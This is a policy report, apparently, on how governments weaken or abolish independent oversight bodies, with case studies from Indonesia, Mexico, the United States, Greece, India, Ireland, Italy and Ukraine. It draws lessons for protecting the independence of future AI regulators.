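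Carolien van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett used more detailed data in a 2019 study, which surveyed 78 election bodies in 72 countries and divided legal independence into four parts, covering the institution, its personnel, its finances and its functions. *Election commissions and non-democratic outcomes* (Desatova and Alexander, 2021) reports that van Ham and Garnett found only a weak relationship between legal independence and independence in practice. In a global study from 2015, the political scientist Pippa Norris found no effect of legal independence on the quality of elections, and suggested that some authoritarian governments use independent commissions as window-dressing.

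Some studies are more positive. *Building Better Electoral Management?*, an earlier conference paper, notes that regional studies have found benefits in Latin America and Africa, while global studies tend to find weak or negative relationships. This may be because countries in the same region have more in common, so differences in their laws stand out more. Desatova and Alexander also mention research by van Ham and Staffan Lindberg that found a positive effect in non-democracies, although Norris found none there.

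#### When courts and journalists make up for a weak commission

Birch and Van Ham found that independent courts, free media and active civil society groups could often keep elections clean even when the electoral commission was not independent. All three had their largest effects where the commission was weakest. Courts and civil society stopped making a significant difference once the commission's autonomy reached about 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, while free media continued to help until autonomy reached about 3.

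In The Gambia, for example, the president chose the members of the election commission, which remained under government control in practice. In 2005 the commission announced that people with valid voter cards could vote in by-elections even if their names were missing from the main register. Four opposition leaders sued, arguing that this would allow fraud. The High Court ruled against the commission the day before the vote.

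Partial independence helped less than full independence. Partly independent courts and partly free civil society groups brought no significant improvement, although partly free media did. The result for civil society disappeared when Birch and Van Ham used a different source of ratings. International observers had no significant effect, and the evidence that domestic observers helped was weak.

Outsiders may find it harder to make up for a weak AI oversight body than for a weak election commission. Party agents and journalists can watch thousands of polling stations and compare the results. The evidence about a dangerous AI model is mostly inside the company that built it, and a court can do little if nobody outside knows there is anything to complain about. Laws that protect whistleblowers or give independent researchers access to models would make AI oversight more like elections by giving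 outsiders more of the evidence.

#### When legal independence helps the wrong people

Desatova and Alexander argue that legal independence can even make capture easier. Thailand's election commission, founded in 1997, had nearly every protection that reformers recommend. Its members served a single seven-year term and were hard to remove, and it managed its own finances. These protections shielded the commission from elected politicians, but not from the military, senior judges and the rest of Thailand's traditional elite, who gained control over the selection of its members after a coup in 2006.

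The commission then brought cases that helped the courts dissolve parties loyal to the ousted prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra. Its members were openly reluctant to organise the 2014 snap election called by a later government under Thaksin's sister. Elected governments could do little about this because the commission was independent of them. Desatova and Alexander think direct government control would have made long-term capture by the elite harder, though they do not claim it would have produced better elections.

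An index that measures a body's distance from the cabinet and parliament would count much of this as independence. The case is also a reason not to read too much into Hanretty and Koop's finding on appointments. Who chose the commissioners strongly influenced how they behaved, even though it may have had little to do with the rest of the statute.

#### Gains and losses in Africa

Even where democracy is under strain, not all election commissions weaken. Attahiru Jega, a former chair of Nigeria's election commission, and a co-author examined expert ratings of commissions' performance in 48 African countries between 2012 and 2022, and V-Dem's autonomy ratings for 51 countries from 2006 onwards. According to a summary in The Conversation, almost as many countries improved their commission's autonomy as reduced it, and in many the ratings rose and fell over the period.

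The two researchers looked more closely at Ghana and Zambia, where autonomy had fallen. Zambia's law gave the president considerable power over the commission's leadership and finances, and a government that was weakening democracy made these old problems worse. In Ghana, they attributed the decline mainly to growing hostility between the main parties rather than direct government interference. A committee that had once helped the parties agree on election rules became less effective. Opposition parties attacked the commission's credibility, and disputes moved into the courts and the media.

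As in Ghana, an AI oversight body can lose public trust, and some of its freedom to act, without a minister deliberately attacking it. If one party came to see an AI regulator as its rival's creation, every finding might become a partisan dispute.

### Countries that are becoming less democratic

The V-Dem Institute counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025. In 25 of them (57%), including Hungary, Indonesia, Georgia and Romania, the election commission had become substantially less autonomous since the shift toward autocracy began. V-Dem counts a drop in autonomy only if it is at least half a point on the rating scale and larger than the uncertainty in the scores would explain.

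*Democracy's Core Institution* (Nord, Medzihorsky and Lindberg, 2024), an earlier V-Dem report covering a longer period, identified 82 episodes since 2000 in which a country became more autocratic. Commission autonomy fell in 39 of them (48%). It rose in 35 of the 80 episodes in which a country became more democratic. The later report's higher figure of 57% might mean that governments now target commissions more often, but the two reports cover different sets of countries and use somewhat different rules.

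These figures may exaggerate how closely commission autonomy tracks democracy as a whole. V-Dem identifies the episodes from a broad index of electoral democracy. That index includes a measure of clean elections, which is based partly on ratings of commission autonomy. A sharp fall in a commission's autonomy can therefore help put a country on the list.

The other 19 countries are not necessarily examples of commissions staying independent. Some commissions may have had little autonomy left to lose, and others may not have received a new rating because their country held no national election. The United States, for example, is on V-Dem's list but held no national election in 2025, so its election ratings did not change that year.

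The figures also qualify Birch and Van Ham's hopeful result about courts and journalists. Of the 44 countries, 32 had stepped up media censorship and 30 had increased repression of civil society, both more than the number where the commission lost autonomy. A government that wants to control its election commission often also represses the groups that could make up for a weak one, so reformers cannot assume those groups will still be there when needed.

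### Do better laws cause more independence?

Even a strong link between good statutes and independent bodies would not prove that the statutes caused the independence. Governments that respect watchdogs may write better laws for them, but would have left them alone without those laws. In that case, studies will overstate how effective the statutes are.

Conversely, a country may strengthen its laws because it has a problem with interference. Birch and Van Ham note that many countries made their commissions legally independent in response to badly run elections. Strong statutes will then be common in troubled countries, so they will look less effective in studies than they are.

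A simple equation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that

D = bF + cR

where D is a body's de facto independence, F is its formal independence and R is the government's willingness to respect it. A researcher who cannot observe R compares bodies with different statutes and estimates the effect of F as

b + cg

where g is the average difference in R between bodies whose formal independence differs by one unit.

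Suppose b is 1, so the law helps, and c is 2. If respectful governments write stronger laws and g is 0.5, the researcher gets an estimate of 2, twice the true effect. If troubled countries write stronger laws and g is −0.5, the researcher gets an estimate of 0 and finds no effect, even though the law works just as well as in the first case.

Both distortions probably occur. Hanretty and Koop reduce them by adjusting for the rule of law, but the rule of law is only a rough guide to how a particular government treats a particular agency. The weak results for election commissions may partly reflect the second distortion, since reformers have promoted independent commissions most heavily in new democracies with a history of bad elections. The estimates for courts and media could also be distorted, because a government that tolerates critical newspapers may also be less inclined to rig elections.

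In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, governments run elections directly, yet Desatova and Alexander report that the election bodies are highly independent in practice. Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Thailand and Venezuela have legally independent election commissions with little independence in practice. These cases show that legal independence neither guarantees independence in practice nor is always necessary for it, whichever way cause and effect run on average. Maggetti found the same for regulators.

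The studies are also consistent with a modest benefit from better statutes, at least in countries where governments generally obey the law. Hanretty and Koop point out that legislators can rewrite a statute far more easily than they can improve the rule of law. The designers of an AI regulator may therefore have good reason to fight for strong legal protection even if they expect it to help only a little.

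It is unclear whether a statute helps more where courts and other checks are strong. The model of interference described earlier suggests that it often would. Hanretty and Koop's analysis doesn't settle this because it estimates a single effect of formal independence for all 17 countries. Researchers could learn more by following the same agencies before and after a change in their statutes, in countries with strong courts and in countries with weak ones.

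## Case reports of governments weakening oversight bodies

Case reports can show how a government weakened a particular oversight body, including who acted first, what reason the government gave, and sometimes how much work the body did before and after. Statistical studies lack this detail because they average over many agencies and years.

### A change of legal status: Indonesia

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) dates from 2003. It could tap phones and run sting operations to catch officials taking bribes. *Indonesia's KPK* (2019), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute, reports that 124 members of the national and provincial parliaments were implicated in corruption cases between 2004 and 2016. National legislators were trying to limit the KPK's powers as early as 2011.

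The KPK survived several attacks before 2019. The researcher Jeremy Mulholland writes on the website New Mandala that police investigated the commission's chair in 2009 and that a court convicted the chair of murder on manufactured evidence. In 2015 the KPK named a police general as a corruption suspect just when the leader of the ruling party, PDIP, wanted the general to run the national police. The KPK's leaders then faced criminal charges that Mulholland calls trumped up, and the attorney general later dropped them.

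PDIP also revived a bill to put a powerful supervisory board over the KPK. By February 2016 the bill had provoked demonstrations and heavy press coverage, and the KPK's chair threatened to resign if President Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, endorsed it. Jokowi met parliamentary leaders, who took the bill off the next day's agenda but kept it on the list for later consideration. The KPK could have been counted as a success that year, although Mulholland already found its new leaders divided and more hesitant than their predecessors.

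Parliament took up the revision again in September 2019 and moved much faster. RSIS reports that it completed the revision between 5 and 17 September, shortly before its term ended on the 30th. The new law made the KPK part of the executive branch and turned its employees into civil servants. It created a five-member supervisory board, chosen by the president, and required the KPK to get the board's written permission for wiretaps, searches and seizures. It also allowed the KPK to drop cases it had not finished within two years.

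Three days before the law passed, Jokowi and parliament appointed a new KPK chair, the police officer Firli Bahuri. The KPK's ethics council had disciplined Firli for meeting a provincial governor who was under investigation. According to Verfassungsblog's *Reinstating Corruption* (2020), 500 KPK employees declared that they opposed the appointment.

Several things had changed since 2016. Mulholland and the political scientist Arbi Sanit argue in East Asia Forum that KPK investigations had reached people close to both Jokowi and PDIP's leader, Megawati Sukarnoputri. Jokowi also owed his re-election partly to Megawati and other party bosses, who were rivals but shared an interest in a weaker KPK. After going along with public opinion in 2016, he sided with the bosses in 2019. He had just won the second of the two terms the constitution allows, so he had less to fear from voters. Timing probably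 mattered too. Opponents had months to organise while the 2016 bill was pending, but the mass student protests of 24 September 2019 came a week after parliament passed the law.

The government said that the law would strengthen the KPK, and Jokowi described the changes as "minor" and said they would improve its performance. Some of them are defensible as written. Many countries require investigators to get outside approval before tapping a phone, the supervisory board had to answer requests within 24 hours, and the law still described the KPK as free from any influence. Critics replied that this approval usually comes from a judge, whereas the president had picked the members of the KPK's board. Civil servants are also easier to transfer to other ministries, so investigators have a reason not to upset a ministry where they may have to work one day.

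The KPK's enforcement work declined under its new leadership. It carried out 2 sting operations in the leadership's first six months, according to Verfassungsblog, compared with 8, 5, 15 and 7 in the same months of the previous four years. In its second month, the new leadership announced that it was ending 36 investigations. In January 2020, KPK investigators tried to search PDIP's offices over an alleged bribe to an election commissioner, but failed because the supervisory board had not approved a warrant.

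The law may not explain the whole drop. The new chair took over around when the law took effect and openly preferred preventing corruption to making arrests, and the six months included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But two is well below the lowest earlier figure, and the failed search shows one way the new rules obstructed a case.

The staffing change took longer to have its full effect. KPK employees had to pass a test of national loyalty to become civil servants. In 2021, 75 of them failed, and the KPK dismissed 57, including some of its best-known investigators. In May of that year, the Constitutional Court had struck down the requirement for the board's permission, but it left the board and the civil-service rules in place. An agency may need years to replace experienced investigators, even if a court quickly restores its legal powers.

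In June 2026, Indonesia's President Prabowo Subianto called for stronger oversight bodies, and the country's anti-corruption agency, the KPK, announced that it would assess its needs (Antara News, *Indonesia's KPK reviews needs after Prabowo anti-graft push*, 2026). By October, however, the government was considering changes to the definition of corruption offences, with the stated aim of giving investors more legal certainty (Lai, *Government weighs changing corruption law to boost investment climate*, 2026). *Proposal to narrow definition of corruption draws flak* (Juwita and Lai, 2026) reports fears that a narrower definition would weaken enforcement. Such a change can limit what an agency may pursue without amending its statute. A government could do the same to an AI regulator by narrowing the definition of high-risk models.

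### Abolition: Mexico

Mexico's transparency and data protection institute, INAI, could order ministries to release documents that they had refused to give journalists. The constitution had guaranteed the institute's autonomy since 2014, so the government could not abolish it with an ordinary law.

The government could, however, leave seats empty. INAI had seven commissioners and needed five to hold a meeting. In March 2023 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador vetoed two people the Senate had chosen to fill vacancies. Another commissioner's term ended that month, which left four, too few to meet. Thousands of appeals piled up until the Supreme Court allowed the board in August to meet with four members.

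In February 2024 López Obrador proposed a constitutional amendment to abolish INAI along with several other autonomous bodies, but he did not yet have the two-thirds majority he needed to pass it. The elections that June brought his coalition close to that majority, and Congress passed the amendment in November under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum. It appeared in the official gazette on 20 December. In March 2025 new laws transferred most of INAI's work to the government's anti-corruption ministry.

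The government argued that INAI was expensive, duplicated the work of other offices and had done little to stop corruption. It added that citizens would keep their constitutional right to information. INAI cost about a billion pesos a year, only around 0.01 per cent of federal spending. The more serious objection to the change is that a minister the president can dismiss now oversees decisions on whether other ministers must release embarrassing documents.

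The constitution gave INAI about as much legal protection as a body can get. López Obrador wanted to get rid of it for much of his presidency but could not because of that protection. The protection failed once a single coalition could amend the constitution, so it depended on election results, which the drafters could not control.

### Removing members: the United States

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether American counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Its members can read classified files, but they can only advise the president and Congress. Its influence therefore depends on access to secret information and on what it publishes, which makes it more like an AI testing institute than most older oversight bodies are.

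The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members to conduct most of its business. In January 2025 it had four members. The new Trump administration asked the three Democrats to resign and dismissed those who refused, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* notes that one of the Democrats was about to leave anyway, so dismissing just one of the other two would have left the board with too few members for most of its business.

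More than two dozen organisations protested, including the privacy group EPIC, which pointed out that the administration had given no reason for the dismissals (EPIC, 2025). The White House later defended them on constitutional rather than personal grounds, arguing that the president has "the power to remove personnel who exercise his executive authority".

The board's statute did not make clear whether the president could dismiss members at will. Under the original 2004 law, members served "at the pleasure of the President", according to the opinion in *Travis LeBlanc v. United States*. Congress later dropped that phrase and gave members six-year terms, but it never explicitly restricted their removal. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful, because a president with the power to dismiss members at will would control the board that was supposed to oversee the government.

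The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the court wrote that Congress must use very clear language to restrict removal and had not done so. The dismissed members warned that the board would be left without a quorum, but this did not persuade the court.

*Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported in October that the appeals court was waiting for the Supreme Court to decide a related case. In that case, the justices later overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected some regulators. The privacy board's case was still open in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the dismissed members. By then they had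 been out of office for most of two years, and a government can gain a good deal from a dismissal that lasts this long even if it eventually loses in court.

Without a quorum, the board could not open new projects or close existing ones, but its staff could continue work that members had already approved. In October 2024, three months before the dismissals, the board had prepared for this by adopting rules for operating without a quorum. In December, it approved a new review of Section 702, the law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications, including their messages with Americans, without individual warrants.

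PCLOB published the review in April 2026 as its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*. It is a staff report, and according to a footnote, no board with a quorum voted on it. Staff concluded that the programme was among the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that recent reforms were working. They also worried that the FBI might now be searching the data for information about Americans too rarely. In 2023 a majority of the board had called for a court to approve such searches, and Williams had dissented.

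One civil liberties advocate quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed the new report as "a BethCLOB report", and another described Williams as hostile to civil liberties concerns. A spokesperson replied that the board was still producing professional staff reports under rules that a full board had adopted.

The report may be accurate. FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general had also found that the FBI was following the rules better. The report also shows that searches involving sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, which is awkward for the government. In autumn 2026, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, the staff published another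 report, which found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked "rigor and clarity".

The board still made its views public, but it no longer had members who disagreed with each other. Readers of the 2023 report could compare the majority's case with the dissent, but by 2026 Williams, the former dissenter, was the only member left. Nobody had to instruct her to change her views, and an outsider might find no evidence of pressure on the staff. An AI institute could change in the same way if a government removed every board member who favoured stricter testing.

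In July 2026 Trump also dismissed two members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, and a third resigned. This left the commission with no members four months before the midterm elections, according to Roll Call's *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members* (2026).

### Replacing members during an inquiry: Greece

Greece's constitution guarantees the independence of ADAE, the authority that protects the secrecy of phone calls and messages. In 2020 a financial journalist, Thanasis Koukakis, asked ADAE whether anyone had tapped his phone. The national intelligence service had tapped it. In March 2021, before ADAE replied, parliament took away ADAE's power to tell people about wiretaps ordered on national security grounds.

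The affair became a national scandal in August 2022, when the government admitted that the intelligence service had also tapped Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader. Someone had separately tried to infect his phone with Predator, a commercial spyware. The head of the intelligence service and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis called the wiretap legal but politically unacceptable, and the government denied using Predator.

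ADAE began checking telephone companies' records. In January 2023 the Supreme Court's chief prosecutor said in an opinion that, under a law passed a month earlier, ADAE could not check the records on behalf of people who wanted to know whether they had been targets. The opinion also mentioned criminal penalties. ADAE's chair, Christos Rammos, a retired judge, continued anyway and confirmed to the leader of the opposition that the intelligence service had tapped a minister and senior military officers.

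In September 2023 a committee of parliament replaced several ADAE members while the authority was preparing to decide whether to fine the intelligence service. The government said, correctly, that the members' terms had already expired. They had stayed on because parliament had not chosen successors, so the governing party could easily remove them when it wanted.

Opposition parties complained about the timing and argued that the vote fell short of the three-fifths majority the constitution requires, a threshold Greece had lowered from four-fifths in 2019. The European Parliament criticised the replacements in a resolution the following February. This does not prove that the government acted to prevent a fine. But a rule that members leave on a fixed date, with a successor chosen in advance, would have removed the opportunity to do so and the suspicion that it had.

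### Controlling appointments: India

India's constitution protects the chief election commissioner from dismissal about as strongly as it protects a Supreme Court judge. But it lets the president, who acts on the government's advice, appoint commissioners until parliament passes a law on how to choose them. Parliament passed no such law for more than seventy years, and governments of all parties chose the commissioners themselves.

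In March 2023 India's Supreme Court ruled that, until parliament passed a law on the matter, a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose the country's election commissioners. The government introduced a bill in August, and parliament passed it in December. The law replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister nominated by the prime minister, which gives the government two of the three votes.

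Ministers correctly argued that the constitution gives this decision to parliament and that the court had intended its own committee only as a stopgap. The law also gives the opposition a role in the process, which it did not have before 2023. Opponents instead compared the law with the court's committee, and by that standard the government had regained control nine months after losing it.

The committee first met under the new law in March 2024, just before a general election, to fill two of the commission's three seats. The opposition's representative, Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury, dissented and complained that he had received a list of 212 names only the night before. The government's two votes were enough to appoint both commissioners.

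There is no good before-and-after measure of the law's effects. Opposition parties have accused the commission of favouring the government, but they made similar accusations before 2023, when the government also chose the commissioners. The law's clearest effect was to prevent a reform. A count of laws that weaken oversight bodies could easily miss this one, because it left the commission's powers and protection from dismissal largely unchanged.

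### A lobbyist in Ireland and an investigation in Italy

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU privacy regulator for Meta, Google and Apple, which have their European headquarters in Ireland. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former senior Meta lobbyist as a new commissioner. *Open letter* (2025), from the digital rights network EDRi, states that the appointee advocated for Meta until August 2024. EDRi and 40 other organisations asked the European Commission to assess whether the regulator could still be independent. The letter cites the EU court's ruling against Hungary for ending a data protection supervisor's term early.

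The Irish government defended the appointment by saying that the candidate had come through an open competition run by the public appointments service. People who have worked for a technology company also know how it operates, and a regulator that refused to hire any of them would struggle to find expertise. The appointee is one of three commissioners and cannot control the regulator alone.

The signatories were partly concerned about the regulator's record. EDRi and its allies wrote that it had often made important decisions only under pressure from other European authorities. The largest example supports them, since the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 after the board of European data protection authorities instructed it to impose a fine. But the slow enforcement came before the appointment, so the appointment cannot have caused it.

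The case shows how a government's appointment power can lead to industry capture. Ireland collects large amounts of tax from the technology companies based there, so its ministers may prefer a lenient regulator even without lobbying. The usual protections, a fixed term and protection from dismissal, would not help, because they would make a commissioner with industry sympathies harder to remove. Countries that host large AI developers will face the same temptation, and few people both understand advanced models and have never worked for a developer.

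In January 2026, police searched the offices of Italy's data protection authority as part of a corruption and embezzlement investigation into its entire board. *Independence as Immunity* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes the allegations, which include misusing official cars and accepting free business-class flight passes in return for dropping or reducing penalties. The article also discusses a case against Meta that could have led to a €44 million fine. The authority reduced the fine, which later lapsed because of missed deadlines. Outsiders can't tell whether a missed deadline results from a bribe, a staff shortage or incompetence.

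No court had yet tested these allegations, but the article's main argument does not depend on a conviction. European law has detailed rules protecting data protection authorities from outside interference, but far fewer on who should investigate the authorities themselves. Pietro Paolo Gilardino, who wrote the article, proposes a European ombudsman to investigate their conduct and finances, along with compulsory peer reviews.

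Indonesia's government also presented the KPK's supervisory board as a way to improve the agency. The president chose the board, which could block individual searches. Gilardino's proposed ombudsman, by contrast, would be outside the Italian government's control and would have no say over privacy decisions. An AI regulator will also need outside audits, partly because its staff will handle valuable commercial secrets. The auditor should be able to examine expenses and conflicts of interest but not to stop an inspection.

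### Why these cases exaggerate some dangers and miss others

Researchers and journalists write about these bodies because something went wrong, so these cases cannot show how often governments weaken oversight bodies or which protections work. Several of the weakened bodies had strong legal protection, but many others with similar protection may have had no trouble and attracted no attention.

The same problem affects warning signs. Imagine 100 oversight bodies, of which governments weaken 10. Suppose a hostile bill came before parliament in 8 of those 10 cases, but also in 30 of the other 90. A researcher who studied only the weakened bodies would find a hostile bill in 80% of cases and might conclude that such bills usually succeed. But only 8 of the 38 bodies that faced a bill, or 21%, were weakened. A hostile bill is still a useful warning sign, because only 3% of the bodies that faced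 no bill were weakened.

Published cases also overrepresent open attacks, which leave more of a record than quiet pressure does. Countries with free media produce more reports than countries where journalists are afraid to write them. People who write about a case often took part in it or hold strong views on it. Most of the evidence on the Irish appointment, for example, comes from organisations that campaigned against it.

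Whether an oversight body appears to have survived also depends on when the case report ends. Indonesia's anti-corruption commission (KPK) was still intact in 2016 but had been weakened by the end of 2019. Mexico's transparency institute (INAI) won in court in August 2023, sixteen months before an amendment abolished it.

Case reports are better at showing what is possible, because one well-documented case is enough. INAI's abolition shows that constitutional status does not always save a body, and the American board shows that dismissing members can change a body's conclusions without anyone giving an order.

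### The usual order and the early signs

Governments in these cases often began with easy moves, such as complaining about the body's expense or competence, leaving seats empty, or waiting for terms to run out. Prosecutors or police sometimes threatened the body's leaders, as in Indonesia and Greece. Governments tended to change appointments and legal powers later, and they abolished the body last, when they had enough votes. This order fits the idea that a government chooses the easiest form of interference that will work, although a handful of cases can only suggest a pattern.

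The order of steps changes when a stronger one is easy to take. The American president could dismiss members of the privacy board without a new law, so dismissal came at the start. India's government had a parliamentary majority and went straight to a new appointments law. The amount of warning therefore varied greatly.

| Body | Early public sign | Decisive move | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
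| Indonesia's KPK | Attempt in parliament to curtail its powers, 2011 | New law, September 2019 | About 8 years |
| Greece's ADAE | Loss of its power to notify people of wiretaps, March 2021 | Replacement of members, September 2023 | 2½ years |
| Mexico's INAI | Veto of two commissioners, March 2023 | Constitutional amendment, December 2024 | 21 months |
| India's election commission | Government bill, August 2023 | New law, December 2023 | 4 months |
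| US privacy board | Requests to resign, January 2025 | Dismissals, January 2025 | Days |

Vacancies are among the most useful early signs because anyone can count them. The important number is how many more departures would leave the body without a quorum, which was very few for INAI in early 2023 and the American board in early 2025. A low quorum makes a body harder to paralyse, but it also lets a small group of loyalists act in the body's name. Letting members serve until their successors arrive reduces the risk of paralysis, but it also lets the government choose when to replace them, as in the Greek case. A better solution is to have someone outside the government automatically fill any seat that stays empty for more than, say, three months.

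An oversight body's budget can grow and still fall short of its workload. FRA, the EU's rights agency, reports that nearly all European data protection authorities had received more money and staff, yet 20 considered their funding insufficient in 2023. A staff member at one authority told FRA that complaints had risen by 80% in two years. If that authority's budget had grown by 20% in that time, it would have had a third less money per complaint. Governments had also given these authorities new duties without the money to carry them out. Such underfunding usually reflects neglect rather than hostility, but it leaves an authority just as weak.

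A bill deserves particular suspicion if it gives the executive a say in individual investigations, or if parliament rushes it through at the end of its term. A sudden fall in output, like the fall in the KPK's sting operations, is also a warning, though much of the damage may already have happened by then. Outsiders could track how many models an AI testing institute tests before release, how many reports it publishes, how long each report takes and how many senior evaluators leave. They would need several years of figures from before any trouble started to compare against, so the institute should publish them from its first year.

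## Case reports of oversight bodies that held

Some oversight bodies have faced similar attacks and kept their independence, or lost it and got it back. Comparing them with the bodies that failed is a better way to learn which protections work than studying the failures alone.

### Ukraine's nine-day law

After the revolution of 2013–14, Ukraine created two agencies to pursue corruption among senior officials, partly because the EU pressed for them. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates, and the Specialized Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) prosecutes the cases. Since 2019 a separate High Anti-Corruption Court has tried them.

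In the summer of 2025 the investigations reached people close to President Volodymyr Zelensky. In June NABU charged Oleksiy Chernyshov, a deputy prime minister and friend of the Zelensky family. Media reported that it would soon charge Timur Mindich, a longtime business partner of the president. On 21 July the Security Service, which answers to the president, searched the agencies' premises. It accused one detective of leaking secrets to Russia and another of helping his father sell industrial hemp in Russia. According to *Ukraine* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, the searches were illegal because the service had no warrants.

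The next day, parliament was considering a bill about people who had disappeared near the front line. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that amendments on the two agencies unexpectedly appeared in the bill and that a committee recommended a vote the same day. The bill passed by 263 votes to 13. It allowed the prosecutor general, a presidential appointee, to see all of NABU's cases, give its detectives binding instructions and reassign cases if they disobeyed. Zelensky signed it that day, saying the country had to combat Russian infiltration.

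Protesters gathered in Kyiv, Lviv, Odesa and other cities that evening, in the first anti-government demonstrations since Russia's full-scale invasion. The following night, between 10,000 and 16,000 people protested in Kyiv. The EU's enlargement commissioner called the law a serious step backward. On 23 July, after two days of protests and talks with Western partners, Zelensky promised a new bill, according to RBC-Ukraine.

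On 24 July the president submitted a bill that cancelled the changes but added lie-detector tests for NABU staff. *Ukraine's Anti-Corruption Agencies Say Zelenskyy's New Draft Bill 'Restores' Their Independence* quotes NABU saying that both agencies had helped to prepare the text. Parliament passed it on 31 July by 331 votes to none, according to JURIST's *Ukraine parliament restores anti-corruption agency independence following mass protests*. Parliament has 450 seats, so at least 144 deputies must have voted for both laws.

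The government seems to have misjudged the reaction. OSW wrote on 23 July that Kyiv did not expect a strong response from the EU or the United States. Ukrainian leaders hoped that the threat from Russia and the planned peace talks would keep EU governments from criticising them strongly or cutting aid, and the Trump administration showed little interest in the rule of law in Ukraine. In terms of the earlier model, the government acted as if q were low and found out within two days that it was high. OSW was too pessimistic in expecting the president's office to gain almost complete control of anti-corruption work.

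Observers differ on how much foreign money helped. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, argues that the conditions attached to aid saved the agencies, with help from the protesters. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, credits public protests and a firm EU reaction. UNITED24 Media says the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had tied continued financial and military support to anti-corruption safeguards. Szeligowski (2025), in *Ukraine Risks Long-Term Consequences from “Anti-Corruption” Power Grab*, doubted that military aid was at risk, because Ukraine's partners had other reasons to provide it, but expected the EU and IMF to tighten their conditions for financial support.

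The protests and the foreign criticism came at almost the same time, so the timing cannot show which mattered more. They probably strengthened each other. According to the European Endowment for Democracy, polls show 75% of Ukrainians support the EU's practice of tying money or membership to reforms. This support made it hard for the government to present the EU's objections as foreign interference.

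### What the agencies did after the reversal

Four months later NABU released recordings from a 15-month investigation into an alleged $100 million kickback scheme at Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. Mindich, whom investigators identified as the organiser, had fled hours before they arrived. Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, resigned. In August 2026 investigators charged a presidential deputy chief of staff, Iryna Mudra, as Sukhov (2026) reports in *What does Ukraine's latest corruption scandal tell us about how Zelensky governs?*

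*Fight Against Corruption. The Broader Picture* (Klein, Popova and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the agencies opened 360 cases and named 107 suspects, and the anti-corruption court convicted 76 people. Klein argues that being close to the president no longer guarantees protection from investigation.

In September 2026 NABU charged a senior prosecutor in another case, and investigators searched the office of the prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, who then resigned. *Disgraced top prosecutor’s attack on anti-corruption bodies may trigger a political crisis* (Sukhov, 2026) describes what followed. On 14 September Kravchenko left the country and announced charges against NABU's head, Semen Kryvonos, over an alleged bribe in 2014 and allegedly forged documents. Kryvonos called the charges fabricated. Kravchenko's former office then posted a statement saying the reported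 charges were untrue and also "canceled". Zelensky suspended Kravchenko the same day and asked parliament to dismiss him.

The July 2025 law would have put Kravchenko in charge of NABU's cases. If it had survived, he could have seen the file on his own office and tried to take the case away from the detectives, which is unusually direct evidence that reversing the law mattered.

The agencies also have critics. KP.UA's *"It's a political weapon"* summarises an article in The Economist that describes them as a law unto themselves, able to choose when and how to intervene in politics. Berezhna (2026), in *Loud searches and a resignation, but no verdict in half a year*, reports an expert's doubts about the case against Yermak. The first complaint is partly fair, since an agency that publishes recordings of a president's associates can end careers long before a trial. The lack of a verdict is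 weaker evidence against the agencies. Klein notes that a former head of the tax service, arrested in 2017, was sentenced only in 2025, partly because his lawyers dragged out the trial.

The pressure continued, and some of it was harsher than the "soft" administrative and budgetary measures Szeligowski had predicted. ZMINA's *Ukrainian anti-corruption agencies face searches, surveillance and political pressure* (2026) describes a report by civil society groups for the European Commission. Katola's *Days before the EU grades Ukraine, watchdogs flag trouble with a condition* (2026) adds that the authorities had suspended, charged or detained NABU staff and that detectives had been bugged. A year after the July law, SAPO's head, Oleksandr Klymenko, complained that the people behind it had been promoted, according to the Ukrainian newspaper Dzerkalo Tyzhnia.

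The EU has had less success in changing the system around the agencies. In November 2026 the Commission reported that Ukraine had passed no laws that significantly advanced its anti-corruption framework (Powers, 2026, *EU hails Ukraine's accession drive but flags hurdles in rule of law*). The Commission wanted a more transparent way to choose the prosecutor general and criticised Ukraine's resistance to giving independent foreign experts a role in nominating judges. Three weeks later, *EU calls for robust integrity safeguards amid concerns over reform backsliding* (Sukhov, 2026) quoted an anonymous civil society source as saying that Commission officials had agreed not to insist on a decisive role for those experts in choosing Supreme Court judges.

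### Mexico's election institute

Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) runs federal elections and issues the voter card that most adults use as everyday identification. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had distrusted the country's election authorities since he narrowly lost the 2006 election, which he called fraudulent. In 2022 he proposed a constitutional amendment to replace INE with a new body with leaders elected by popular vote. On 6 December the amendment fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the lower house.

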